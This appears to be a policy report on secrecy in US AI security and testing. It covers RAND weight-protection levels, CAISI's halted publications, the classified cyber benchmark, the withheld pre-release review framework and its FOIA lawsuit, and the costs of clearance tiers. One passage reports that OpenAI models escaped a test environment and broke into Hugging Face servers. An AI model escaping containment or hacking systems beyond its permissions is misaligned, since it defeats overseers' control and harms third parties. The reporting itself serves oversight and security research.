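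The memorandum's closest thing to a government standard is an order to write baseline AI security practices for national security agencies. Officials must also develop standard test methods, including some for high-security AI systems, "at appropriate classification levels". A classified annex on sensitive issues was due by 3 September, and the partnerships, baseline practices and test methods by 3 October. Private engineers could learn a lot from the test methods, but only from those officials choose to publish.

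A company's access to this help may also depend on its relations with the government. Under the memorandum, agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies can make exceptions of up to a year for purposes that include sharing threat intelligence. A company in a dispute with the government might therefore need a waiver to keep receiving warnings about foreign hackers.

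Congress has concentrated on guidance. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601*, part of the annual defence law, requires the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to develop guidance on defending AI from theft by other states. A separate bill, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, covers AI whose theft would pose "a grave national security threat". FedScoop reported in November 2025 that the bill would have the same centre write a security "playbook". Companies can ignore guidance unless a law or contract makes it binding. Gekker and colleagues point to a proposal that could do so by setting security requirements for companies that supply AI to the Defense Department.

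### How each part reaches engineers

The definitions of RAND's security levels and the general principles behind them are public. This research is most reliable on defending against the least dangerous attackers, because RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. There is much less agreed advice on how to stop an intelligence service.

Companies normally keep their security weaknesses and audit results private. Gekker and colleagues report that a failure at one organisation often remains unknown to others until it happens again. They propose a centre where AI companies would report incidents under agreed rules, as banks and energy companies already do. The Frontier Model Forum already does some of this for its members, but companies worry about competition law, legal liability and helping their rivals.

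This secrecy makes it hard to know how well protected any company's weights are. In a 2025 talk, *Security*, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most leading laboratories were between SL2 and SL3, and noted that this was "not publicly stated anywhere". The commentator attacksurfaceai put them at roughly SL3 in *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Neither estimate is an audit. The same commentator described a reported breach in April 2026, in which outsiders used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Reaching a model isn't the same as copying its weights, but the incident shows how a supplier can weaken a company's defences.

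Intelligence about foreign attackers is often classified. Before a company can receive and store it, the government must clear both the premises and the employees who will read it. Those employees still can't share it with uncleared colleagues. Clearing more people would help, but AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) reports that background checks can take months or years, and that by some measures nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China. Many of them might never get a clearance. Nevo told AI Frontiers that the strictest rules would apply only to small groups working directly with the weights, which would make the problem more manageable.

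An agency can also write an unclassified version, as the National Nuclear Security Administration did with its list of nuclear risk indicators. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the AI Security Center write one on the methods foreign states use against AI companies' staff. Engineers could act on the warning immediately, but they would have trouble telling whether it was wrong or out of date because the evidence would stay secret.

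Designs for government systems can be controlled or classified. If a company designs a secure data centre for the Defense Department, the drawings could be CUI, and a design for a classified network could be classified. The engineers might then need permission to reuse their work on the company's commercial systems. General rules are easier to reuse. For example, Thiergart and colleagues could use the government's requirements for secure rooms because the Office of the Director of National Intelligence publishes them.

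### Should companies publish their security designs?

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured the whole system except the key. Cryptographers still follow this principle because designs tend to leak, while a key is small and easy to replace. Publishing a design also lets outsiders find mistakes, as an outside researcher did in the 1990s with the US government's Clipper chip.

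Some protections for weights meet Kerckhoffs's test. At SL4, hardware limits how much data can leave the system that holds the weights, and a thief who knows about the limit still can't get the data out any faster through those connections. RAND's example is a limit of 5% of the size of the weights per year, so copying all of them would take 20 years. However, RAND also warns that a thief may not need the whole file, and advises companies to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of it. The time needed would then be:

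10% ÷ 5% per year = 2 years

The model would probably be out of date by then, but it could still be dangerous. RAND published its figures, so anyone can do this calculation and argue for a stricter limit.

Other protections work only if attackers don't know about them. One is a decoy, such as a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when someone opens it. RAND includes decoys at SL3 and recommends hiding them from most of the company's employees, but it also notes that many experts think decoys don't work.

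The comparison with cryptography has limits. Nevo pointed out that cryptographers have had "decades of trial and error" and know that a key can survive 100 million uses without leaking. In 2025 he knew of no equally reliable way to protect the weights of a model connected to the internet. A published design for an AI data centre therefore deserves less confidence than a published cipher. But confidence in ciphers comes from decades of attacks by outsiders, who can test data centre designs the same way only if they can see them.

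The argument for secrecy is strongest for operational details, such as a building's floor plan, the names of people with access, or a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. A company can replace a leaked key in minutes, but rebuilding a data centre because its floor plan leaked could take years. At SL4, RAND tells companies to treat the sensitive details of their weight security as confidential. Companies can do this and still publish the general design, much as the government publishes the rules for secure rooms but not the plans of a particular one.

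From SL3 upwards, RAND calls for a highly skilled outside team to check the details that stay secret, with a large budget, employee logins, and access to the system's design and code. Such a team can find flaws that someone reading a published standard could not. But the company chooses the team and normally keeps the results private, so outsiders can't tell whether the team had enough time and access, or whether the company fixed the flaws the team found.

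## US government tests of AI cyber capabilities, from published reports to a classified benchmark

Outsiders would know more about AI companies' models if a government body tested them and published the results. In the United States, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, published some test results until June 2026. That month President Trump ordered a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests) for models' cyber capabilities, and officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. By the end of October the government had also refused to release its rules for reviewing new models.

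### Who tested what before June 2026

In October 2024, the Biden White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) divided the testing of AI models among several agencies. The memorandum, known as NSM-25 and since rescinded, assigned unclassified testing to the AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. The institute would ask companies for access to models before release and look for risks such as hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and models acting on their own. The NSA had 120 days to prepare classified tests of whether models could help with offensive hacking. The Department of Energy would lead nuclear testing, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration, and could use Restricted Data.

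Two agencies would therefore test the same model's hacking ability. The NSA could use attack methods known only to people with security clearances, while the institute could discuss its results with any of a company's engineers. Agencies also had to send their results to the institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed, so its staff might notice if the classified and unclassified tests gave different results.

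The institute had to give developers feedback and send the President a report at least once a year, but the memorandum did not require it to publish its test results. Officials could therefore stop publishing them without changing any rule.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That month it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies often gave it versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. Staff from other agencies could join the evaluations, and gave feedback through an interagency taskforce that CAISI chaired. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, so some of the work could become secret even before Trump's order.

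CAISI's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The center published some of its work, including research on serious security flaws in open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave officials 60 days to create two things (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

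One was a "classified benchmarking process" to assess the cyber capabilities of AI models and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting other officials. The government can share its assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't explain how a company's engineers without security clearances could use them.

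The other was a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered and, if it is, give officials access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

In the order's text, the 30 days come before the developer plans to release the model to trusted partners. News reports usually describe them as 30 days before public release, but the public could wait longer. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) mentions a two-week restricted release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. If partners had exclusive access to a covered model for that long after a full 30-day government review, the public would wait 44 days.

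The relevant section of the order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models, so a company can legally refuse to take part. But ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models offline. De Mooy suspects that the laboratories cooperate because resisting would leave them worse off.

The order also transferred leadership of the work to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which must consult several other bodies, including the Commerce Department. It does not mention CAISI. It created a classified process for the same subject without requiring an unclassified one alongside it, though it did not abolish CAISI's unclassified tests.

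The benchmark itself is easy to classify under the ordinary rules because the government is producing it and it concerns vulnerabilities in computer systems. If the questions were published, companies might train their models on them, as with any benchmark, and a question that involves exploiting an unpatched flaw would show attackers where the flaw is.

### CAISI stops publishing

About a week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they implemented the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The *Journal*'s unnamed sources linked the instruction to growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyber attacks or biological weapons.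 CAISI was still expected to test models and work with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

The pause seems to have been broader than the order required. The order classifies only the cyber benchmarking, but the reported instruction covered CAISI's model reviews in general.

Members of both parties objected. On 30 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's involvement but argued that open findings help other researchers and testing organisations (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He pointed to the DeepSeek research, in which CAISI had warned American businesses about unsafe software.

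In August Ro Khanna, a Democratic representative, wrote to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, asking him to explain why CAISI had been unable to publish its assessments (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). His letter also shows that the pause had at least one exception. In July CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute released a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

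Citing press reports, Khanna complained mainly that CAISI had stopped publishing the results of its tests of Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Under the administration's AI plan of July 2025, CAISI was supposed to run these tests and publish the results "as appropriate". If CAISI has stopped, protecting a secret hacking benchmark can't be the reason, because a model's answers about Chinese politics don't show how well it can break into a computer.

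CAISI also lost two directors. Collin Burns lost the job in April after four days, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The head of CAISI's parent institute took over temporarily. By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but still no permanent director. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes an order telling the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which is probably the reason for the new name.

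Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that this would let politics influence the findings. Others thought it could bring the centre more attention and money. Outsiders could more easily tell who was right if the centre were still publishing, because they could check whether its conclusions matched its test results.

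### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The official wouldn't describe the contents, and added that the administration wouldn't necessarily "broadcast them to everyone" just because they were unclassified.

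The next day, officials went through the framework with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would receive the details, but people briefed on the meetings described some of those details in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). They said the framework applies to closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, though it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release.

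The framework excludes open models, which outsiders can test themselves. Hardly anyone outside the company and the government can test unreleased closed models, particularly without their safeguards, so the framework's secrecy matters most for those models.

The secrecy could also reduce participation in the voluntary scheme, because companies that officials hadn't briefed might know too little about it to join, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision not to release the framework publicly "baffling" in Fortune's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

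### The lawsuit

On 7 August Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework, its legal basis, and details of who was taking part and on what terms. It asked similar questions about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities the administration had set up under the same order. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, and its *Complaint* (2026) does not seek the classified benchmarks or thresholds. A week later, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right urged the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

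The government's first response was 132 pages, nearly all redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost nothing in them except the names of two officials involved in the discussions. In September the two sides reached an agreement, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. But at the end of October the administration declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

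Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's letter of 30 October and the accompanying list of records. The government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page:

- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government cited national security, a cybersecurity law from 2015, and the protection of internal advice.
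- A seven-page draft of the June order, dated 24 May, was the only record it offered on the legal basis for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. It withheld this as internal and legal advice.
- The other 28 records, mostly emails, told AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The government said it had drawn up the partners from confidential customer lists.

The national security claim is hard to reconcile with what the official implied in August. The exemption the government cited applies only to information that officials have properly classified under an executive order. If the framework was unclassified on 3 August, someone must have classified it later. The Obama administration's classification order allows this even after a member of the public has requested a document, but a senior official must direct it for each document. If the framework was already classified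 when officials went through it with companies on 4 August, everyone who saw the classified parts needed a clearance.

The letter doesn't settle the matter, because its phrase "grave damage to national security" doesn't match the wording for any of the three classification levels. The 2015 law is also an odd fit, because it mainly protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government, not rules the government writes. No court appears to have ruled on any of these claims.

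The status of each part of the system is therefore quite different:

| | Status | What the public knows |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark tests** | Classified | They measure cyber capabilities |
| **Threshold for a covered model** | Classified | The NSA's director sets it |
| **CAISI's model reports since June** | Mostly unpublished; markings unknown | A preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 |
| **The framework** | Apparently unclassified in August; withheld partly on national security grounds in October | Its title, date and length, and accounts from unnamed sources |
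| **Trusted partners** | Withheld on national security and commercial grounds | The government drew on companies' customer lists |
| **Legal basis** | Withheld as internal and legal advice | One draft order exists |
| **Models reviewed, and the results** | Unknown | No official figures |

It is also unclear whether companies can still share unreleased models with other governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The answer matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which has tested American models before their release and could provide a second opinion if it still has that access.

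### Publishing the rules but not the tests

The White House did not answer when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private. It describes the framework's general aims in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, where it promises to protect American systems and intellectual property without burdening companies with regulation. The October letter adds the claims about national security and customer lists.

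Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. Hackers seeking an unreleased model could use a list of trusted partners to choose which organisations to break into, and details of where the government stores models would also help them. But officials could redact those details and release the rest, and they could publish the criteria for choosing partners without naming any. The government told Protect Democracy that it couldn't separate out any part for release, which is surprising for a document meant to explain how companies can take part.

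De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable and that some technical details should stay classified. But she wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence, and a time limit for reviews. Once the limit passed, a company could release its model unless officials invoked a specific legal power. Companies would receive written reasons and could appeal. Each year the government would publish how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

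She cites export control as a precedent. For decades the government has published technical limits, such as encryption key length, so that companies could work out their obligations, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

One objection to publishing a threshold is that developers would aim just below it. As De Mooy acknowledges, this is a problem for thresholds based on computing power, because a company can measure how much it uses and stop short. A company can't easily aim for a particular score on a secret test, since it hasn't seen the questions. A very detailed threshold might also show foreign intelligence services what the NSA finds difficult, but a general description, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help, would reveal much less.

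Publishing outcomes is also risky, because news that officials had restricted a model would draw attention to its abilities. But a restriction is hard to hide once a model has customers, as Fable 5 did in June.

Protect Democracy gives a recent example of how much people can disclose about AI and hacking. In July, OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About six weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page report on what had gone wrong. On the same day, two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis of roughly 1,300 transcripts. Researchers trying to prevent another such attack could read both, but they couldn't find out whether the government's review tests for the same behaviour.

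Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would put oversight of the most advanced models under civilian leadership. She said AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). A civilian agency wouldn't necessarily be more open, though, since CAISI was already part of one when officials told it to stop publishing.

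De Mooy's proposal would let outsiders check whether officials follow their own rules and treat companies alike, but not whether the benchmark measures hacking ability correctly. If a dangerous model passed a faulty test, the published record would show only that the government had reviewed the model and allowed its release. Someone would have to examine the classified tests to find the fault.

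## What each tier costs in people, time and money, followed through one project

Anyone who examines a classified test needs a clearance, an approved room and a computer authorized for classified information, all of which take time or money. The other tiers also require time or money, and the easiest way to compare them is to consider the same project under each.

In this invented project, a small non-profit laboratory has ten researchers and 13 weeks to test a new AI model, Osprey, for dangerous capabilities. Six of the researchers are US citizens, and the other four are citizens of Britain, Canada, India and China. The British researcher has a green card, and the other three have temporary visas. Nobody has a security clearance. The team plans to ask Osprey about biology and nuclear weapons, set it hacking exercises, and see whether it can reproduce a list of attack methods supplied by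 a federal agency.

A real team could easily have more foreign members. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of the top-tier AI researchers working at US institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. First degrees are an imperfect guide to nationality, since some of these researchers will have become US citizens, and the rules treat a naturalised citizen like any other.

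### Sorting the parts

The team asks five questions about each part of the project:

1. **Does it contain nuclear weapons information?** Osprey's answers about bomb design might be Restricted Data, and nobody on the team could tell. The team drops these questions and suggests that the National Nuclear Security Administration ask them instead.
2. **Did the government supply or pay for anything?** The agency supplied the attack methods. If they are classified, so is any write-up that restates them. A private foundation paid for everything else.
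3. **Is there a contract clause?** If the attack methods are unclassified, the agreement with the agency may still require the team to protect them as CUI.
4. **Will a foreign national see controlled technology?** Some tools for the hacking exercises may be on the Commerce Department's list, as may a detailed protocol for growing a pathogen. The three researchers with temporary visas might need licences to see them.
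5. **If none of these applies, has the team chosen to withhold?** The team wants to keep its biology questions private so that AI companies can't train on them.

The team has to continue through the questions after a yes, because a document can be in two tiers at once. It also has to repeat the fourth question after the fifth, because a decision to withhold a result can remove its exemption from export controls.

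The costs are easier to see if the whole project falls into one tier at a time.

### If the team only withholds its results

All ten researchers start on the first day. They can use Osprey over the internet, along with any other model they can get. Secrecy requires little beyond the time they spend deciding what to release. For example, they might publish Osprey's scores but keep the questions secret.

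The main practical worry is keeping the questions private. If the team doesn't trust Osprey's operator to delete them, it has to use open-weight models on its own machines.

### If the work is export-controlled

Seven people can start at once, including the British researcher, who needs no licence because of a green card. The other three have to wait for licences before they see anything controlled.

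Commerce's rules give officials 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, not counting time the applicant spends answering questions. The average was 38 days in fiscal year 2023, according to Reuters, which reported in August 2025 that thousands of applications had since stalled. The project has 910 person-days (10 people for 91 days). If three people had to wait 38 days, it would lose 114 person-days, about 13%. If they had to wait 90 days, it would lose 270, about 30%, and the three would have one day left to work.

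The Chinese researcher might never get a licence. If the material falls under the State Department's rules for military technology, the government's policy is to refuse.

Premises cost little extra, but the team needs separate folders, access logs and probably a lawyer. It also has to be careful with hosted models. The Commerce rules don't count sending properly encrypted data abroad as an export, but that exception may not cover questions sent to a hosted model, because the operator has to decrypt them to answer and some of its engineers may be foreign. The team can still publish its results, and published results are usually free of the Commerce rules altogether. If Commerce applied an order like its June 2026 one to Osprey, the three could lose access to the model within hours.

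### If the work is CUI

All ten can take part if their work serves the agency's purpose, unless the agency limits the material to US citizens, which would leave six. The larger obstacle is the laboratory's computers, which must meet the 110 requirements of SP 800-171.

The official cost estimate comes from a proposed contracting rule in the Federal Register (2025). In the first year, a small business would need about 1,560 hours of work on the standard at $95 an hour, plus $27,500 of hardware and software, for a total of $175,700. Each later year would cost $103,800. Larger organisations would spend $683,400 in the first year and $574,000 in each later year. Three people working full-time would take 13 weeks, the length of the whole project, to put in 1,560 hours. The team could start the project before completing them all, though, because some of those hours are for scans and tests during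 the year.

The Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026) estimated that defence certification costs a small firm a total of up to about $388,600 if it can assess itself and $593,800 if it needs an outside assessor. A certification lasts three years, and the Federal Register's figures add up to $383,300 over that period, so the two estimates nearly agree if SBA was counting all three years. The Pentagon's figure of just over $37,000 for a small firm, which DefenseScoop reported, covers only the self-assessment and its paperwork.

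By SBA's figures, the outside assessor adds about $205,000. The laboratory avoids this for now because the Pentagon has suspended the requirement. If the requirement returned unchanged, the laboratory might also have to wait for an assessor. SBA counted about 100 approved assessors and more than 120,000 small businesses that would have needed to comply, though some could have assessed themselves.

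If the agency tied the material to a critical programme, the laboratory might also have to meet an enhanced standard. The Federal Register's estimate put the added cost at $202,500 for a small business. The government expected only about 160 contractors to need to meet this standard.

The civilian rules are still changing. The government reissued its proposal in June 2026 with several concessions to contractors, such as 72 hours instead of eight to report a breach and more freedom in how they would train staff (Lee, 2026, *The FAR Overhaul’s CUI Rule Heads to Formal Rulemaking*). But the new version also requires a later revision of SP 800-171 than the one used for the cost estimate, so the actual cost could differ (*FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Framework as Part of Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, 2026).

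The proposal would limit which models the team can test, because a cloud service that handles CUI would have to meet security requirements equivalent to the "moderate" level of FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services. If Osprey's developer hosts the model on servers that don't meet those requirements, the team couldn't enter the controlled attack methods into it. The team would also need the agency's permission to publish anything that restates those methods.

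### If the work is classified

None of the ten can start yet. Only US citizens can get a security clearance, so at most six of them ever will, although the government occasionally gives a non-citizen with rare skills limited access to material up to Secret. Britain is more flexible, and foreign nationals can hold its standard clearance for secret work. That clearance depends more on how long a person has lived in the country than on citizenship, though some posts are open only to British citizens.

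The six then have to wait for their clearances. Employees of defence contractors wait an average of 197 days for Secret and 243 for Top Secret, according to the latest figures from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for people with clearances. The wait would therefore be more than twice the project's planned length. For Top Secret, the paperwork takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and the decision 126.

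Official figures can suggest a much shorter wait. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 60 days for a Top Secret investigation, but this excludes the slowest tenth of cases and the time for paperwork and the final decision. It also shows pending investigations rising from 98,000 in January to over 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year. GAO found that 86% of the timeliness data it analysed were inaccurate, a third of them by 20% or more, so comparisons with earlier years are unreliable.

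The government's own testers have the same problem. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency is helping to lead the new reviews of AI models, and in September its acting head said that roughly 250 prospective hires were awaiting clearance (DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

The council estimated from incomplete data that about 80% of the people being vetted can begin work after a preliminary decision, though they may not yet have access to classified information. Someone who already has a clearance can move to a new organisation within the Defense Department in about two days. The delay therefore falls mostly on newcomers, and a laboratory staffed by former officials could start months before this one.

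The laboratory also needs a secure room to work in. For intelligence secrets, this must be a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), built to keep intruders out and sound and radio signals in. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives a cost of $350 to $1,000 per square foot, so a 1,000-square-foot room for six people would cost $350,000 to $1 million. Some Secret work needs only a simpler approved room. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) reports that building a SCIF and getting it accredited can take several years, and that small firms can't justify building one until they have classified work, which they can't win without a SCIF.

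In a survey published in 2024, 44% of over 800 companies ranked access to classified environments as the greatest barrier to working with the government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces*, which cites the survey, proposes that small firms and universities share rooms run by an outside company. One operator, Nooks, advertises places for $500 per user per month, according to RADICL's *Nooks' Sean Blackman on Classified Infrastructure as a Service*. At that price, three months of access for six people would cost $9,000.

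The government is also trying to help. In September, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, announced about 50 mobile SCIFs. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that it was unclear whether companies would have to pay to use them. In August, according to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit promised shared classified facilities across the country within a year. Some caution is sensible, because Congress endorsed shared facilities in laws for 2018 and 2022 and, according to the Federation of American Scientists, little measurable progress followed.

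Even with a desk in a shared room, the team could test Osprey only on an accredited network, so its developer would need to install a copy there or already have one on a classified cloud. If the developer refused, the team could test only models already on the network. The team could publish only what the agency cleared.

### The counts side by side

The classified column assumes that the team needs Top Secret clearances and a SCIF.

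| | Voluntarily withheld | Export-controlled | CUI | Classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People who can start on day one** | 10 | 7 | 10 if the computers comply, otherwise none | None |
| **Most who can ever take part** | 10 | 10, if Commerce grants every licence | 10, or 6 if limited to US citizens | 6, barring rare exceptions |
| **Likely delay** | None | 38 days or more for three people | Up to several months to upgrade computers | 243 days; years if the team builds its own room |
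| **Premises and computers** | Little extra | Access controls and legal advice | About $176,000 in the first year | $9,000 for shared desks, or $350,000 to $1 million for a room, plus computers |
| **Models the team can use** | Any it can get | Any that keep controlled material from unlicensed foreign staff | Those on compliant systems | Those on an accredited network |
| **What it can publish** | Whatever it chooses | Usually everything | What the agency permits | What the agency clears |

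The CUI cost comes to more than $17,000 per researcher for a single project. It would be less daunting if the laboratory could spread it across several government projects.

### Costs that don't appear in a budget

Delay can also make the results out of date, because models change so quickly. If the team had applied for Top Secret clearances in mid-June 2026, soon after Anthropic released Mythos 5, an average application would finish in mid-February 2027. Anthropic was reporting results for Mythos 5.1 by September. The team would have to either test an old model or redesign its tests for a new one. Either way, by the time it finished in May, its results might describe a model that few people used.

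Restrictions also stop colleagues from comparing notes, so errors are more likely to go unnoticed. Ten people can form 45 pairs. If only six may discuss the restricted work, 15 of those pairs can talk about all of it (21 if a seventh person is included). The other four researchers can still discuss the open parts with everyone, but they may not know why a colleague has asked them to change a test.

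The harm to careers is harder to measure. Young researchers usually need publications to get their next job, and a hiring committee can't read a classified report. Suppose the Indian and Chinese members of the team are doctoral students. If the project is classified, they can't work on it, and if it is CUI, they might do the work and then be unable to put it in a thesis. Printing the original submission date on a delayed paper, as physics journals did in the 1940s, helps only if the paper eventually appears. Voluntary secrecy can be just as hard on a career, because an employer can withhold a result indefinitely. This hurts students more than senior scientists who already have many papers, so restricted fields may struggle to recruit replacements for their experts.

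### What a restricted team gets in return

A cleared team can learn things that an open team can't. It might learn from the agency's list that foreign hackers have stopped using a technique that features in every public test, or have combined two that look harmless. Without the list, the laboratory could spend its 13 weeks measuring the wrong danger. Weapons specialists can also tell a cleared team whether a model's answer is correct, as the nuclear specialists who tested Claude could.

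Restricted teams often get better access to models too, including versions without the usual safeguards, as CAISI did. An outside researcher who tests the public version may see only refusals, and can't tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or a safeguard is blocking it.

These advantages are real, but only some require a clearance. Intelligence about foreign hackers usually does. Developers decide who can use their models without safeguards, and they can grant that access under an ordinary confidentiality agreement. Anthropic gave participants in its biology trials models without safeguards, and SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release.

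The laboratory could therefore put most of the project in the cheaper tiers. Eight researchers could start the biology questions and hacking exercises straight away, with licences where needed. Two others could test the classified attack methods in a shared room, for $3,000 over three months. Hiring two people who already have clearances might avoid most of the 243-day wait, though ClearanceJobs notes that employers compete aggressively for them.

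The two would then know which of the open exercises were unrealistic but couldn't tell the other eight why. They would need the agency to write an unclassified version of its list, as the nuclear specialists did for Anthropic, and the agency would have to do it within 13 weeks.

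## How errors survive in closed research

If only two members of a team can see part of its work, only those two can find a mistake in it. A simple model gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose that each reviewer has a chance q of catching a particular error, and that reviewers work independently. The chance that the error survives k reviewers is then:

(1 − q)^k

A reasonable value for q is 0.3. In an experiment at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, researchers put nine major errors into each of three papers and sent the papers to the journal's reviewers. On average, reviewers found between 2.58 and about 3 of the nine, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. Training doesn't seem to help much. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, found that it may slightly improve error detection.

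With q at 0.3, an error has a 34% chance of surviving three reviewers and less than a 0.1% chance of surviving twenty. A secret project would then be safe as long as it had enough reviewers with clearances. But real reviewers are rarely independent. People who trained in the same place and use the same software may all overlook the same thing. If b is the chance that all the reviewers share a blind spot that hides the error, its chance of survival becomes:

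b + (1 − b)(1 − q)^k

The table assumes a b of 10%. "Insiders" are the reviewers who may share the blind spot. The "outsider" doesn't share it but is otherwise no better at finding errors.

| Reviewers | Error survives if all are independent | Error survives with a 10% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 3 insiders | 34% | 41% |
| 4 insiders | 24% | 32% |
| 3 insiders and 1 outsider | 24% | 29% |
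| 20 insiders | 0.08% | 10.07% |
| 21 insiders | 0.06% | 10.05% |
| 20 insiders and 1 outsider | 0.06% | 7.05% |

An outside reviewer can reduce risk more than another insider, especially when a project already has many reviewers. In the group of twenty, a twenty-first insider would remove almost none of the remaining risk, while one outsider would remove nearly a third. The choice is closer for the group of three. An outsider only half as good at finding errors would leave that group with a 35% risk, so a fourth insider would be better. The same outsider would still help the group of twenty far more than another insider would.

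### Skipjack and the Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let officials with legal authority listen in. The NSA had designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and classified it Secret. To reassure the public, the government invited outside experts to examine the cipher and report what they found. The five who accepted saw no significant risk that anyone would break Skipjack in the next 30 to 40 years by trying every key, or that anyone could break it with a shortcut (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993, *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*).

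The reviewers reported five weeks after their first meeting. A full evaluation would have taken many person-years, so they concentrated on reviewing the NSA's evaluation and added some tests, which NSA staff helped to run. Some reviewers also had ties to the project or the government. One worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of nuclear weapons, and another was working on an AT&T phone that used the chip. They may have shared some of the NSA's blind spots. The NSA had tried to avoid such blind spots in its own evaluation by including less experienced codebreakers who were "untainted by past approaches".

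The five reviewers' verdict on the cipher has held up fairly well. The government declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998, and *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) reported the first findings from several hours of analysis. A later version, *Initial Observations on Skipjack* (1999), concluded that the cipher lacked a large margin of safety. Biham and two colleagues also used a new technique to find an attack that worked on 31 of the cipher's 32 steps. The attack did not break the full cipher, so the reviewers had answered their main question correctly, but the public learned how narrow the margin was only after declassification.

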